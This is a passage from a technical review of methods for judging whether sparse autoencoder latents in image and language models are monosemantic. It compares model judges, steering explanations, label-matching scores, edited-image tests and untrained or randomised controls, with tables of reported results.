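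| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| The same plus edited images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

If the judge solves some pairs and picks at random on the rest, 59% correct means that it solves 18% of pairs, and 74.1% means that it solves 48%. A sentence therefore describes an ImageNet latent fairly well, but it describes a latent that distinguishes between birds poorly. The low-activation images helped most on the bird and car datasets, probably because they rule out features that the top images share by coincidence.

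The judge did better with images than with sentences, even when both came from the same evidence. On a sample of 200 bird latents, the gap was 0.5 points when the judge had only top images and 5.8 points with the fullest set. Gu and colleagues attribute the gap to how little information a concise sentence can hold. Latents that mix several concepts could also explain it. For such a latent, a judge with reference images can get the answer right by matching the new image to a similar reference, as in Zimmermann and colleagues' task, while a sentence has to name every concept.

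These percentages are also less precise than they look. Accuracy on NABirds with only top images as evidence was 70.6% for one sample of 200 latents and 63.4% for another. Marking the active patches with outlines instead of a coloured overlay lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

There is little evidence that model judges agree with people about image latents. It comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues' 60 explanations and the survey on two latents. Zhou and colleagues also collected ratings from four people and two models, but these varied too much to settle the question. The evidence is somewhat stronger for text. In *From Input to Output* (2026), an automated system gave the same pass-or-fail verdict as each of two annotators on at least 92.5% of 40 text latents.

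### Steering a blank image

All the judges so far start from images that activate the latent, so they can confuse the concept with something that merely accompanies it. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) avoid this by giving a multimodal model a plain white image. Inside the image encoder, they add the latent's dictionary direction to the vector at every position, then ask the language model to describe what the image highlights. They use SAEs with 8,192 latents on the image encoders of two multimodal models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.

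To test an explanation, Ferrando and colleagues had an image generator make pictures from it and measured how strongly the latent fired on them. The AUC is the probability that a generated picture activates the latent more than a random photograph does. They also computed IoU and a CLIP score, which is CLIP's measure of the similarity between the explanation and the latent's top images. The table shows the results for 1,000 latents from a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder. When they showed the judge a latent's top images, they masked the patches where the latent was inactive.

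| Source of the explanation | AUC | IoU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank image | 0.691 | 0.204 | 0.186 |
| Top images | 0.740 | 0.206 | 0.190 |
| Top images with steering | 0.806 | 0.209 | 0.193 |
| Steering with a random direction | 0.439 | 0.149 | 0.179 |
| Steering with a different latent | 0.448 | 0.138 | 0.161 |

Steering alone is worse than looking at top images, but it clearly works, since steering in the wrong direction lowers the AUC to slightly below chance. Combining the two gives the best explanations. The methods ranked the same by AUC in InternVL3 and in a later layer of Gemma 3's encoder, where the combined method reached 0.908 with a heat map instead of the mask.

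The last two rows also show that IoU and CLIP scores do little to distinguish better explanations from worse ones. An explanation of the wrong latent still gets an IoU of 0.138, and the real explanations score only about 0.07 higher. Zhang and colleagues' 0.20 looks less impressive against a baseline like this than against 0.005, although the models and segmentation methods differ. Gu and colleagues had the same problem when they gave the explainer richer evidence. The accuracy of its sentences rose from 62.9% to 67.1%, but the CLIP score stayed at 0.20 and IoU didn't improve. Both measures depend on models that are good at recognising common objects but may be unreliable on the finer details of a bird.

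Steering is most useful for latents that respond to backgrounds. For one latent, the explanation from the top images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the one from steering described dense, intertwining branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents for which the two methods differed most in IoU. For 125 of them, the explanation described an animal when it came from top images with a heat map, but a background when it came from steering. Using masks instead of a heat map, which hides the animal if the latent isn't active on it, reduced that number to 23. These 300 latents are extreme cases, so this mistake must be rarer in the dictionary as a whole.

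The AUC barely penalises this error, if at all, probably because a generated picture of a bird on a branch also contains a branch, which is enough to activate a branch latent. Over the whole dictionary, heat maps gave a higher AUC than masks (0.791 against 0.723), even though they led to more labels with false animals. IoU, despite its faults, was slightly higher for masks.

Explanations obtained by steering can also be unreliable. When Ferrando and colleagues gave the white image to Gemma 3 without any steering, the two smaller versions correctly described a blank image, but the largest described a stylised bird in flight. The largest version gave the best explanations overall, but if it explains a steered latent as a bird, there is some reason to doubt that explanation.

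Steering shows what a latent writes into the encoder, but not when it fires. A latent that fires on both parrots and rulers writes the same vector for both, so the language model will probably name one of the two or some blend. Steering alone can't reveal the mixture, but we can suspect one when the steering explanation disagrees with the explanation from top images. Ferrando and colleagues found that explanations from top images generally scored higher when the two methods agreed.

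### Judges out of their depth

A judge also needs to know the subject. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on its language model, then used GPT-4o to explain the latents and score the explanations by detection. Because earlier work had cast doubt on how well GPT-4o reads X-rays, they gave it only the text that accompanied each image. GPT-4o therefore couldn't detect when a latent fired because of something visible in the image that the text didn't mention.

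The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of activating examples it finds). Only 1.8% of latents scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5. Bouzid and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, which is correct for a judge that flips a coin. But a judge that always answers "yes" would score 0.67, because it finds every activating example and is right half the time, so 0.75 is not a very high threshold.

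Recall was consistently higher than precision, as expected when explanations are too general. Seventeen latents had the same explanation, "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", which fits a large share of radiology reports and so doesn't help the judge identify when a latent is off. The scores alone can't show whether these latents are uninterpretable or the judge lacks the relevant evidence.

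Bouzid and colleagues kept only the last token of each X-ray, so at most three of the roughly 220 tokens in each example came from images. Nearly all of the activations used to train the SAE were therefore on text. Their results are a reason to be cautious about judges that can't see the evidence, but they don't give a rate of interpretable latents in medical image encoders.

### When the highlighted patch is not the cause

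Most of these methods give the judge the location where a latent fires, on the assumption that the cause is there too. This assumption can be wrong in a vision transformer, because a patch token also contains information from the rest of the image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP latent they call "Despair". In one image, it activates most strongly on a patch of floor in the background. They traced this activation back through the network to the input and found that it came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere in the image.

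They tested this tracing method by starting with a blank image and inserting patches of the original in order of importance. The latent's activation recovered faster when they inserted the patches that tracing had picked out than when they inserted those with the highest activation. Tracing did better across layers, and the gain was modest but present even for latents whose active patches matched their meaning. A mostly blank image is an unusual input for CLIP, so the size of the gain may differ for whole photographs.

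Han and colleagues also checked the first 100 latents in each layer by hand for any whose active patches didn't match the cause. They found few before layer 9, and those fired only on the CLS token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where the mismatched latents often represented abstract concepts such as "three". The researchers acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and 14 latents out of 100 is a rough estimate.

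For such a latent, masking the inactive patches can remove the evidence the judge needs, because the judge sees the floor but not the pills. Captions have a similar problem, because the caption paired with the activation describes the floor. Even if the judge gave the right explanation, it would fail on IoU, since an outline of the pills doesn't overlap with the floor. Showing the whole image with a heat map keeps the pills in view, but this format also led to explanations of branches that mentioned birds. Han and colleagues' traced regions could replace the activation maps in either format, but this would require a backward pass through the encoder for each activation explained.

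## Testing the scores against one another, annotated concepts and untrained dictionaries

Human ratings, similarity scores and model judges are different proxies for monosemanticity. If they all track the same property, a dictionary that scores well on one should usually score well on the others, and should also score better than an untrained dictionary. Researchers have tested both expectations, and neither holds reliably.

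### A correlation matrix for seven measures

Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven measures across 27 dictionaries, one for each combination of three kinds of SAE, three encoders and three datasets. Besides MS and their caption-based score, they computed R² and the share of latents active on a patch. The other three measures describe the dictionary. The OOD score measures how far its directions lie from any real patch vector, coherence measures how similar its two closest directions are, and connectivity measures what share of latent pairs ever fire on the same image.

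Chiaburu and colleagues called a correlation high if it was above 0.6 or below -0.6. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures met that threshold, and they were the three pairings of the share of active latents, the OOD score and coherence. MS and the caption-based score didn't correlate highly with each other or with any other measure. They conclude that no single metric can verify interpretability without some ground truth to compare with.

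Across 27 dictionaries, the published means give a correlation of −0.33 between MS and the caption-based score, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.63 to 0.05 if the dictionaries are treated as independent. This is evidence against strong agreement between these two sets of scores, but much weaker evidence that image similarity and model judges measure different things.

The main problem is that their form of MS divides by the number of image pairs, so it depends heavily on how often a latent fires. Across the 27 dictionaries, it correlates at 0.48 with the share of active latents. Raw neurons had a higher MS than SAE latents in all four DINOv2 layers they tested (0.060 against 0.050 in the last layer), whereas Pach and colleagues found the reverse for CLIP.

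The 27 dictionaries also provide less information than 27 independent ones would. About 77% of the variation in caption-based scores lies between the three kinds of SAE. About 48% of the variation in MS lies between the three encoders, and a different encoder was used to judge the images for each. So the matrix mostly compares a few design choices. It also compares only averages, so two scores could agree on which latents within a dictionary are monosemantic but still rank whole dictionaries differently. Correlating the scores of individual latents within each dictionary would be a better test, and the caption-based scores needed for it already exist.

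The coherence values also suggest that some dictionaries were barely trained. All three plain SAEs for DINOv2 had a coherence of 0.3146, and all six for the other two encoders had 0.2111, although they had trained on different images. Separately trained dictionaries shouldn't agree to four decimal places. Among 12,288 random directions, the closest pair would have a similarity of about 0.29 in DINOv2's 384 dimensions and 0.20 in the 768 of the other two. The most likely explanation is that training hardly moved these directions from a shared random starting point. If so, a third of the matrix describes dictionaries whose directions are close to random. Yet these SAEs all reached an R² above 0.92, and their caption-based scores averaged 0.26, compared with 0.08 for the TopK SAEs.

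### Matching latents to labels

Klotz and colleagues compared latents with human labels for images. The labels cover 312 attributes, such as "striped breast", in the bird photographs of CUB, and 80 kinds of object in the everyday scenes of COCO. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs on the CLS tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, with widths from 128 to 4,096. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent.

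In the simplest version, each attribute gets the one latent that matches it best. Precision P is the share of the latent's images that have the attribute, recall R is the share of the attribute's images on which the latent fires, and

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R} .$$

With β = 1, this is the usual F1 score. With β = 0.5, precision counts more than recall.

One latent per attribute is too strict if the SAE has split a concept among several latents. Klotz and colleagues therefore developed Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), which builds a small coalition of latents for each attribute:

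1. Choose the latent that best matches the attribute, normally by F0.5.
2. Set aside the images on which it fires, so that only the attribute's uncovered images remain.
3. Choose the latent that best matches those remaining images and add it to the coalition. The coalition counts as on when any of its members is on.
4. Stop when a new latent no longer improves the coalition's F1, or when the coalition has reached its maximum size, normally three.

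Suppose that photographs 1 to 5 out of ten show a bird with a yellow breast, and that the dictionary has three latents:

| Latent | Fires on photographs | P | R | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small birds | 1 to 8 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| goldfinches | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| warblers | 4, 5, 9 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

One-to-one matching by F1 picks the small-bird latent, which scores 0.77. FBMP picks the goldfinch latent first, which leaves photographs 4 and 5 uncovered. For those two, the warbler latent has an F0.5 of 0.71 and the small-bird latent 0.29, so FBMP adds the warbler latent to the coalition. Together, the goldfinch and warbler latents fire on photographs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, for an F1 of 0.91. The procedure then stops because the two latents cover all the yellow-breasted birds.

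The MATCHScore is the average F1 over all attributes. In the experiments, FBMP beat one-to-one matching for every kind of SAE. But a coalition joins its members with "or", so it helps only when an SAE has split a concept into cases. It can't build "striped belly" from a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies, because that coalition would fire on every image with stripes or a visible belly.

The example also shows that a coalition can match a concept that none of its members represents. The goldfinch latent doesn't represent yellow breasts, and it may well stay active if someone paints a goldfinch's breast grey.

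### Changing one attribute at a time

Klotz and colleagues test for this with pairs of images meant to differ in only one respect. For the bird set, synCUB, they gave the image editor Flux2 a photograph to edit and a reference photograph showing the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast in place of a plain one. For synCOCO, the editor removed every instance of one kind of object from a scene. People checked every synCOCO pair, but only the synCUB pairs that a classifier had flagged. After these checks, synCUB had 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes, and synCOCO had 2,534 pairs covering 79 kinds of object. A blind recheck suggested that roughly 10% of the unflagged bird edits are faulty.

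The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures how the coalitions respond. For each pair, δ is the coalition's state after the edit minus its state before, where on is 1 and off is 0. Averaging δ over pairs gives Δ_add for the coalitions of attributes that the edits add, and Δ_rem for those of attributes that the edits remove. Then

$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem} .$$

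Suppose ten edits turn a grey breast yellow. If the coalition for yellow breasts switches on in six pairs and off in one, Δ_add is 0.5. If the coalition for grey breasts switches off in four pairs and on in one, Δ_rem is −0.3, and the TAPAScore is 0.8. The maximum is 2 for synCUB but 1 for synCOCO, where edits only remove things, so scores on the two sets aren't comparable.

A coalition might also respond to edits unrelated to its attribute. On average, 21% of the coalitions for untouched attributes switched on or off in synCUB, and 12% did in synCOCO. Klotz and colleagues describe these rates as low, but 21% is quite a lot for an edit that should change a single attribute. The switches don't necessarily inflate the TAPAScore, because random switches in opposite directions cancel out. Some may come from accidental changes by the editor.

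### Matching and response in wider dictionaries

A wider dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that matches an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues confirmed that the MATCHScore of an untrained SAE rises steadily as its width grows from 128 to 4,096 latents. They therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score from the trained SAE's and report the difference as ΔMATCHScore. The table shows how ΔMATCHScore and TAPAScore changed with width for CLIP, using FBMP.

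| SAE | Birds: match | Birds: response | COCO: match | COCO: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises to 2,048, then drops | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Rises, then levels off | Falls in the widest dictionaries |
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows the match | Rises, then levels off | Falls in the widest dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the match | Rises, then levels off | Rises to 2,048, then levels off |
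| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises | Roughly stable | Rises, then levels off | Falls only at 4,096 |

The scores conflict most clearly for the TopK SAEs on birds, where wider dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less to the right edits. Across all the SAEs, match and response correlated positively on birds. On COCO, the correlation was near zero for coalitions and negative for single latents. A good match therefore doesn't guarantee that the latents respond to the attribute itself. For the COCO label "sports ball", for example, the matched latent's top four images were all about tennis, but one showed no ball.

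Klotz and colleagues conclude that greater width can reduce interpretability and that moderate sizes are best. This is plausible for their dictionaries, but there are other explanations for their results. A wide dictionary may split "yellow breast" among ten latents, each monosemantic. FBMP can include at most three of them in a coalition, so an edited bird could activate one of the seven left out, which would lower the TAPAScore. Overfitting is also likely on CUB, which has only about 6,000 training photographs. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed its test images less well as they got wider.

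The pattern was also weaker for DINOv2, where the largest Matryoshka SAEs responded best to bird edits. Even a dictionary with 4,096 latents is at most about five times the size of CLIP's embedding, so these results provide little evidence about the 49,152-latent dictionaries that Pach and colleagues scored.

### Concepts that nobody labelled

An encoder may represent many concepts that the annotations leave out, and matching latents to annotations would miss them. The Brazil latent in CLIP would match none of COCO's 80 labels, and a latent for vanishing points would match none of CUB's. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that some unmatched latents capture backgrounds or low-level patterns.

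A COCO score uses at most three latents for each of 80 labels, or 240 in total. In a dictionary of 4,096, at least 94% of the latents therefore have no influence on the score. For CUB's 312 attributes, the figure is at least 77%. A MATCHScore therefore describes how well a dictionary covers a list of concepts, not how monosemantic its latents are on average.

Labels can also be wrong or too specific. The top four images for the "orange upperparts" coalition were all orange birds, but three were orange underneath and so counted as errors. A latent for orange plumage in general would be perfectly monosemantic. For "striped breast", some of the errors were mistakes in CUB's own labels. But none of the top four images for "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts, probably because such birds are rare in CUB, and this looks like a real gap in the dictionary.

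Low scores are still somewhat informative despite this objection. Klotz and colleagues also trained a linear classifier for each attribute directly on the embeddings, and for CLIP these classifiers scored well above all the SAEs on both datasets. The embeddings evidently contain information about the labelled attributes that the SAEs don't isolate in a few latents, and missing labels can't explain that gap. But because some concepts have no label, a poor match is weak evidence about whether a particular latent is monosemantic. A high TAPAScore is more informative, because latents are unlikely to respond consistently to the right edits by accident.

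Klotz and colleagues suggest that language models could extend the list of labels automatically. This would bring back the weaknesses of model judges, including their inability to detect or name some concepts.

### Untrained and random controls for image dictionaries

To find out which metrics can detect learning, Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs for CLIP with two controls, a TopK SAE that still had its random initial weights and a set of random activations unrelated to the images. The metrics they tested included MS, averaged over all latents, and two others from earlier work. The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) trains a predictor to link latents to attributes, and CKNNA measures whether images with similar embeddings still have similar latent activations.

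| Metric | Untrained SAE | Random activations |
|---|---|---|
| MS | Close to trained | Close to trained |
| FMS | Close to trained on birds, but not on COCO | Close to trained on birds, but not on COCO |
| CKNNA | Higher than trained | Lower than trained |
| MATCHScore | Clearly lower | Clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | Near zero | Near zero |

So MS was among the metrics that failed, and it failed against both controls. The failure against random activations is surprising because, if MS divides by the total weight of the image pairs, activations unrelated to the images should score at the uniform level. The Matryoshka dictionaries of Pach and colleagues averaged well above that level on ImageNet, so MS can detect some structure in that setting.

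The conditions of the test may account for part of the difference. CUB contains only birds, which look fairly similar. In the smallest dictionaries, 32 of 128 latents fire on each image, so the average latent fires on a quarter of the collection and can hardly be specific. If Klotz and colleagues computed MS by dividing by the number of image pairs, the score would mostly reflect how often latents fire, which is similar for trained and untrained SAEs with the same width and K.

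An untrained SAE is a stricter control than random activations because it still receives CLIP's trained embeddings. Similar images have similar embeddings, so even a random direction tends to pick out images that have something in common. The satellite study *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* found a similar effect, where frozen-decoder SAEs reached most of the MS of trained ones. A mean MS well above the uniform level is therefore evidence that the latents are selective, but not that training the SAE made them so.

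Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained and untrained SAEs for CLIP by eye. They took SAEs from four layers, made copies with random weights, and selected latents that fire on fewer than 0.1% of images. For each latent, they looked at ImageNet photographs from four levels of activation. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the untrained ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Nobody rated these latents blind, so the comparison is only suggestive.

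### Partly frozen dictionaries for language models

The main experiments of Korznikov and colleagues were on language models, mostly Gemma-2-2B. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents alongside three handicapped versions:

- In the *frozen decoder* version, the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, each direction can move, but only while its cosine similarity to its starting value stays at or above 0.8.
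- In the *frozen encoder* version, the encoder weights stay random, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent predicts a property of the text, such as its sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping latent values can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

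| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For the automated interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini explained 200 latents from each SAE and then judged, for each latent, which of 100 passages activate it (half do). The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

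Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that the handicapped SAEs match the trained ones. In their significance tests, with three training runs each, the fully trained SAE was better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The interpretability scores come from a single run. Still, many of the gaps are small, and a reader couldn't tell from a score of 0.88 alone that the SAE was handicapped.

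The soft-frozen SAE may not be very random, though. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value and still reach 0.6 with any perpendicular direction during training (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of some latent reaching 0.8 with an arbitrary feature is practically zero, but 0.6 may be enough for a useful latent. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, probing accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. They didn't repeat the interpretability test at that setting.

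For monosemanticity, the encoder matters more than the decoder because it determines when a latent fires. The encoder trains freely in both decoder versions, so an SAE with random dictionary directions can still have latents that each fire on one concept. This makes the frozen encoder the more relevant control. The interpretability test did much better there, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7, but that is still far more than one might expect from random projections.

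SAE latents might represent concepts in groups, which would make it unfair to test them one at a time. When Korznikov and colleagues repeated the probing test with the best five latents, the trained SAEs beat the best handicapped version by only 3% to 8%. The researchers also point out that defending SAEs this way means giving up individual latents that people can label and manipulate, which is what most people want from an SAE.

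Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. All four kinds of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, even when its width and sparsity exactly match those of the data.

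### Dictionaries for random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs in the normal way on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they used the trained version and versions with random weights, which were either the weights from before training or new ones drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

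Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to generate explanations for 100 latents from each SAE, then scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The test can therefore detect a complete absence of structure, but not the absence of learning. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. This fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that interpretability scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer models.

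Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but generally stayed low in random models, because many of the random models' latents fired on only one or a few tokens.

One possible explanation is that text is sparse, since any given word or topic is absent from most passages, and that random weights preserve this sparsity. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, which is a sparse sum of different directions with the same coefficients z. An SAE could then recover word identities from an untrained network. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser, but they did not establish which effect dominates in transformers.

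### Reading a high score next to a high control

A random control can score highly because the test is too easy or because its latents really do respond to one thing. A latent that fires only on the word "the" is monosemantic even if it comes from a random transformer. Heap and colleagues' result therefore shows that a monosemantic latent need not reflect anything the model has learned, but it doesn't prove that fuzzing measures monosemanticity badly. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs on trained models may still capture learned computation, and Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs.

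The right control depends on the claim:

| Claim | Control | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| The latents are more selective than chance | Random activations, equally sparse | Klotz and colleagues |
| Training the SAE found the concepts | An SAE with untrained or frozen weights | Klotz and colleagues; Korznikov and colleagues |
| The model learned the concepts | An SAE trained on a randomised model | Heap and colleagues |

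With images, the last two claims are particularly easy to confuse. An untrained SAE on CLIP can have fairly selective latents because CLIP itself has learned to group similar images. To test what CLIP has learned, researchers would have to train SAEs on a CLIP with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did for Pythia. Random image encoders probably preserve some structure too, such as colour and brightness.

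The most useful number is the gain over the control. In Korznikov and colleagues' interpretability test, the fully trained SAE scored 0.40 above chance and the soft-frozen control 0.38, so only 0.02 of the score depends on letting the directions move freely. The control needs the same width and sparsity as the trained dictionary, because an untrained SAE can match more labels just by having more latents.

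## Whether images make a latent easier or harder to judge than text

A low rating for an image latent can mean that the latent mixes concepts, or only that its images are hard to judge. Some researchers who work with both images and text have remarked that vision seems much easier to interpret, while *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes labelling the features of multimodal models as difficult and ambiguous. These views may concern different tasks. A judge can see that a latent's examples belong together without being able to name what they share, and can name it without being able to predict which new inputs will activate the latent.

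### Two ambiguous latents

Suppose one latent's top images all show birds on branches, and another's top passages all come from contracts and contain the phrase "pursuant to". The examples in each set clearly belong together, but they don't show what the latent responds to. The image latent might respond to birds, to branches, to birds on branches or to perched animals in general. The text latent might respond to the phrase, to legal writing, to the phrase only within legal writing, or to the idea of following a rule, however it is worded.

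For each latent, two new inputs are enough to separate these four readings:

| The image latent responds to | Squirrel on a branch | Bird on a wire | The text latent responds to | Contract with "as required by" | School newsletter with "pursuant to" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| branches | fires | silent | legal writing | fires | silent |
| birds | silent | fires | the phrase itself | silent | fires |
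| birds on branches | silent | silent | the phrase in legal writing | silent | silent |
| perched animals | fires | fires | doing what a rule requires | fires | fires |

A polysemantic latent for "birds or branches" would also fire on the squirrel and the bird on a wire. A gull swimming on open water distinguishes it from a latent for perched animals, because the gull is a bird but isn't perched. A contract clause with neither phrase provides the same test for the text latent. A careful judge would want several examples of each kind, since any one photograph or passage may differ from the top examples in other ways.

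The two latents are equally ambiguous, but the text latent's ambiguity is much easier to resolve. Anyone can type "Pursuant to popular demand, the cake stall is back" and run it through the model. For the image latent, someone has to find suitable photographs or edit existing ones, and edits can have side effects, as they did in Klotz and colleagues' bird photographs.

### Arguments that images are easier

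People can take in a grid of images at a glance but must read passages one at a time. The best evidence on speed comes from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced MILAN, a program that describes neurons in image models. To provide its training data, online workers looked at a neuron's top 15 images, with the active regions highlighted, and summarised them in a sentence. This took about 30 seconds. Reading fifteen 32-token passages, or roughly 360 words, would take about a minute and a half at an ordinary speed, not counting the time to write a summary.

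The gap is probably smaller for a latent like the legal one, because a reader will notice "pursuant to" in every passage within seconds if the active tokens are in bold. Images have a clearer advantage when the shared property is spread over the whole passage, as a legal tone would be. Speed mainly helps a judge see that the examples belong together, and a judge who glances at the birds on branches still can't tell which of the four readings is right.

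A second argument is that images need no surrounding context. Pach and colleagues point out that a word's meaning is often unclear without the whole sentence, while an image can activate a unit by itself. This is an advantage for latents on the CLS token, because the judge sees exactly what the encoder saw. With text, a short excerpt from a contract might leave out an earlier paragraph that made the latent fire.

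Longer excerpts would help with that, but they may make judges less consistent. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which studied how people label texts in general, not latents, human coders disagreed more on longer texts. Length was the only one of six text properties that had a statistically significant association with disagreement.

But an image needs no surrounding context only because it already contains so much. A photograph of a bird on a branch also shows the sky, the lighting and perhaps some leaves, whether or not they matter to the latent. The completeness Pach and colleagues describe is therefore also the main reason we can't tell from the top images what the latent responds to.

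A third argument is that a program can compare images without labels, as MS does, but it can also compare passages of text by their embeddings, so this isn't a special advantage of images. Such comparisons also show only that examples belong together. If the examples are all photographs of birds on branches, their similarity doesn't show whether the latent responds to the bird or the branch.

### Arguments that images are harder

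People find it hard to tell which part of an image activates a unit. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this on neurons in InceptionV1. They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the neuron more.

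The online participants were right 60% of the time without any other information, and about two-thirds of the time with nine strongly activating photographs for reference. Blurring everything in the reference photographs except the most important patch made no real difference, and the two lead researchers did about as well as the online participants. People did better, at about 80%, in the 2023 study that showed them two whole photographs. They seem to be better at recognising the right kind of picture than at finding what matters in it. Sparse latents might be easier to judge than these neurons, many of which probably respond to several things.

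Text is ambiguous in a similar way. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), online workers rated and labelled latents of language models. A common mistake was to label a latent by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlook a grammatical pattern, such as firing on plural nouns. A worker making this mistake might well label the legal latent "contracts" even if it fires only on "pursuant to".

Seeing exactly where a latent fires would help the judge. Chiaburu and colleagues marked the activations on the images in their survey, and most participants could name the branch latent even though all the photographs were of birds. One participant thought the latent might relate to the animal's habitat or size, because it fired around the bird's body.

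Such marks can mislead, as with the "Despair" latent of Han and colleagues, because a patch token contains information from the whole image. A text token also contains information from other tokens, but in a typical language model it comes only from earlier ones. If the legal latent fires on "to", the cause must be that word or something before it, and a judge can delete the earlier sentences one by one to see when the activation drops. For the bird latent, the cause could be anywhere in the photograph, and blanking out part of it gives the encoder an unusual picture.

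Textures and layouts are also hard to put into words. In *Network Dissection* (2017), people judged whether a given phrase described most of the highlighted patches for a neuron in an older scene classifier. When people checked human-written labels a second time, they confirmed 91% in the fifth layer, where many neurons respond to objects and parts, and between 76% and 83% in the four earlier layers. These figures cover only neurons whose labels people had already accepted once, which was 76% of the fifth layer but only 49% of the second. The follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), singles out textures as difficult to label.

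Grammatical latents may be as hard to judge in text as texture latents are in images. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, workers rated the interpretability of latents from 0 to 100. Latents that mattered for subject-verb agreement averaged 62, while those that mattered for a task about people's professions averaged 82. The two groups may differ in other ways too, but the gap fits the workers' habit of looking for topics. Text has a clear advantage in that labels can quote it. A latent that fires on "pursuant to" can be named with that phrase, whereas someone has to describe the texture of bark in words.

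### What the collection of images hides

Collections such as ImageNet, where most photographs show one main object, can make a latent look like a detector for a class of objects. In *SALVE* (2025), an SAE on a vision transformer had latents dominant for particular classes, including churches and English springer spaniels. The researchers used heat maps to check that the latents responded to the church and the dog. But a latent that is strongest on springers could respond to spaniels or dogs in general. Its activations by class can show this only if the collection contains other dogs.

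Dog breeds make up 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In a 2024 SAE trained on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, the dog latents had many breeds among their top images and were much less tied to a single class than the other latents. The SAE might have had trouble separating breeds, but ImageNet might also be a harder test for dog latents than for others, because it contains so many images of similar breeds. If the collection had included only one breed, the same latents would have looked like clean detectors for that breed.

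The same dictionary had a latent for Italian things. Its top images included several ambulances, because ambulances are an ImageNet class and so many of the Italian things in ImageNet are ambulances. Someone who saw only those images might reasonably have called the latent "ambulances and Italy" and marked it as polysemantic. The choice of image collection can therefore make a latent look either purer or more mixed than it is.

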